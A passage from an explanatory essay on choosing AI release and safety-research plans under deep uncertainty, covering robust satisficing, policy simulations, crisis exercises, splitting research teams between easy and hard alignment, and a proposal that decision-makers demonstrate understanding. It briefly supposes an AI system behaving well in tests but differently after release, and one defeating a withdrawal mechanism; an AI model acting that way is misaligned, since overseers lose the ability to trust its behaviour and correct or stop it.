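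Mogensen and Thorstad raise this problem in general terms. Counting futures seems to treat each one as equally likely, although the method is meant for people who have no probabilities. They suggest a possible reply for analysts who count probability distributions instead. If the evidence does not single out any distribution as correct, counting distributions does not imply how likely each is to be correct. This reply is not available to analysts who count futures, because exactly one future will happen, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection "harder to evade" in that case.

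*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes how analysts can also revise the list of futures after a preliminary analysis to highlight the differences that matter to the decision. This is a good way to discover how a plan could fail, but it makes the final count even harder to interpret. The method therefore seems more reliable for finding a plan's weaknesses than for choosing the best plan. In the table above, the useful result is that limited release fails when it turns out to be irreversible, so the developer can next investigate whether the release could be reversed.

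Counting every option that is satisfactory under a distribution, rather than only the best one, avoids vote-splitting. Mogensen and Thorstad compare probability distributions to voters. Suppose limited release is best on 60% of the distributions and full release is best on 40%. If the developer then considers two versions of limited release, and each is best on 30% of the distributions, full release becomes the option that is most often best.

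They also prefer to define "satisfactory" by a fixed standard rather than by regret, which is the usual measure. Adding an option can change the regret of every other option, as it did when the developer could bet against its own system. And if every option led to the same catastrophe, they would all have zero regret, but nobody would call the result satisfactory.

Nobody yet knows whether robust satisficing leads to better long-term decisions, because the method is recent and its results will take decades to appear. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that, for now, the case for it must rest mainly on intuitions about how people ought to choose.

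### Have people used these methods for AI policy?

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applies robust decision making to automation policy. It compares 81 packages of incentives and disincentives across thousands of simulated futures that differ in, for example, the rate of automation and how much it improves productivity. All the best packages strongly encouraged "vertical" automation, which improves processes that are already automated. Whether governments should also encourage the automation of new tasks depended mainly on how hard those tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself.

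These results concern growth and inequality, not catastrophe. Sytsma could simulate them because economists have models of how incentives affect production. Nobody has a comparable model of how training an AI system affects what it will do in an irreversible situation. A simulation of the release decision would need the transfer assumption as an input, so it could show what might happen if the assumption is false, but not whether it is false. Sytsma also describes robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcomes across scenarios. Unless someone has weighted the scenarios by likelihood, that figure is only the share of simulations in which a policy succeeds.

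Using several models reduces the dependence on any one of them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by their largest regret across 100 model structures assembled from published work. The literature still determines which possibilities are considered, and a mistake shared by all the published models would affect the whole ranking. Researchers on catastrophic AI risk have much less established modelling to draw on.

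Other groups explore AI futures through exercises with people rather than simulations. Rich Girven reports that his team ran 52 two-hour crisis exercises about AGI over a year, each based on one of nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers and industry leaders as players. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that in July 2026, 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations mapped two very different economic futures and worked back to actions worth taking that year. Such exercises can show how people might respond under pressure, which a simulation may miss. But they cover only a few futures, and an action that does well in all of them can still fail in one that was left out.

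### Research for easy and hard cases

A developer also has to decide what safety research to fund without knowing how difficult alignment is. If it is easy, improved versions of today's methods will be enough. If it is hard, those methods will fail on more capable systems, and only a new understanding of how the systems work will help. Unlike a release, a research budget is easy to divide between these two possibilities.

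Suppose a company has ten research teams and needs only one to succeed. Each team improving today's methods has an independent 50% chance of success in the easy case and none in the hard case. Each team looking for new methods has a 20% chance of success in the hard case and, to keep the example simple, none in the easy case.

| Teams on today's methods | Teams on new methods | Chance of success if easy | Chance of success if hard |
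|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 93.8% | 73.8% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 89.3% |

Someone who is 90% sure that alignment is easy would do slightly better by putting four teams on today's methods and six on methods for the hard case than by putting all ten on today's methods. The split gives an overall chance of success of about 92%, compared with about 90%. This is because of diminishing returns: the last six teams on today's methods add only about six percentage points if alignment is easy, while the same teams working on the hard case would add 74 points if it is hard. Putting all ten on today's methods is better than this split only for someone more than about 92% sure that alignment is easy.

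The advantage disappears if research on the hard case needs a large concentrated effort, so that six teams would achieve nothing but ten might succeed. It also shrinks if the teams' failures are linked, for example because they all rely on the same mistaken theory. Someone also still has to decide what the hard case is, and a company could divide its budget carefully between two cases while nobody works on a third.

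Dividing the research does not by itself settle whether a developer should release a system. If the teams working on today's methods succeed and the others fail, the developer has a method that works only if alignment is easy, and releasing the system would mean assuming that it is. Methods that help in both cases are therefore especially valuable. For example, a reliable way to withdraw a system is useful whether alignment is easy or hard, as long as the system cannot defeat it.

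### Making understanding part of the decision

None of these methods helps much if the person who approves a release does not understand what it assumes. In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues proposed requiring developers to demonstrate that understanding. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, once showed that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think this sign of understanding is becoming less reliable, because companies are in a hurry and can use AI to generate documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them.

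They want decision-makers to understand the system and its surroundings, the argument that it is safe, the decision, and why they framed it that way. The framing matters because a choice between releasing the system and withholding it may leave out the option of a limited release.

The developer would first write an "Understanding Basis", which would have to show that the safety argument is logically sound and rests on evidence, and that its simplifications are true enough for the decision. In it, the developer would also compare the argument with outside sources and explain any disagreement. The person deciding would then write a "Personal Understanding Statement", claiming that they understand enough to make the decision. They would support this claim by showing that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They would also have to list what they do not understand and say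 whether it matters.

For the transfer assumption, an examiner might ask an executive to predict what the company would see in the first month after release if the assumption were false. An executive who realized that everything could look normal would find it hard to defend a plan that relied on spotting trouble early.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on their invented robot company and on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which involves much more uncertainty and higher stakes. They found that they could apply it to both, and that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. But they were trying out their own method, and no company was waiting to release a product. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but didn't give them to anyone, so nobody knows whether they can distinguish real understanding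 from good preparation.

A decision-maker could also understand the transfer assumption perfectly and still be wrong to rely on it. The proposal is more useful when understanding is lacking. Barrett and colleagues suggest that being unable to understand a highly advanced AI "may itself be a useful thing to understand". If an executive has to write down that nobody at the company can explain why good behaviour in tests should continue after release, they have a reason to choose a more limited release or not to release the system at all.
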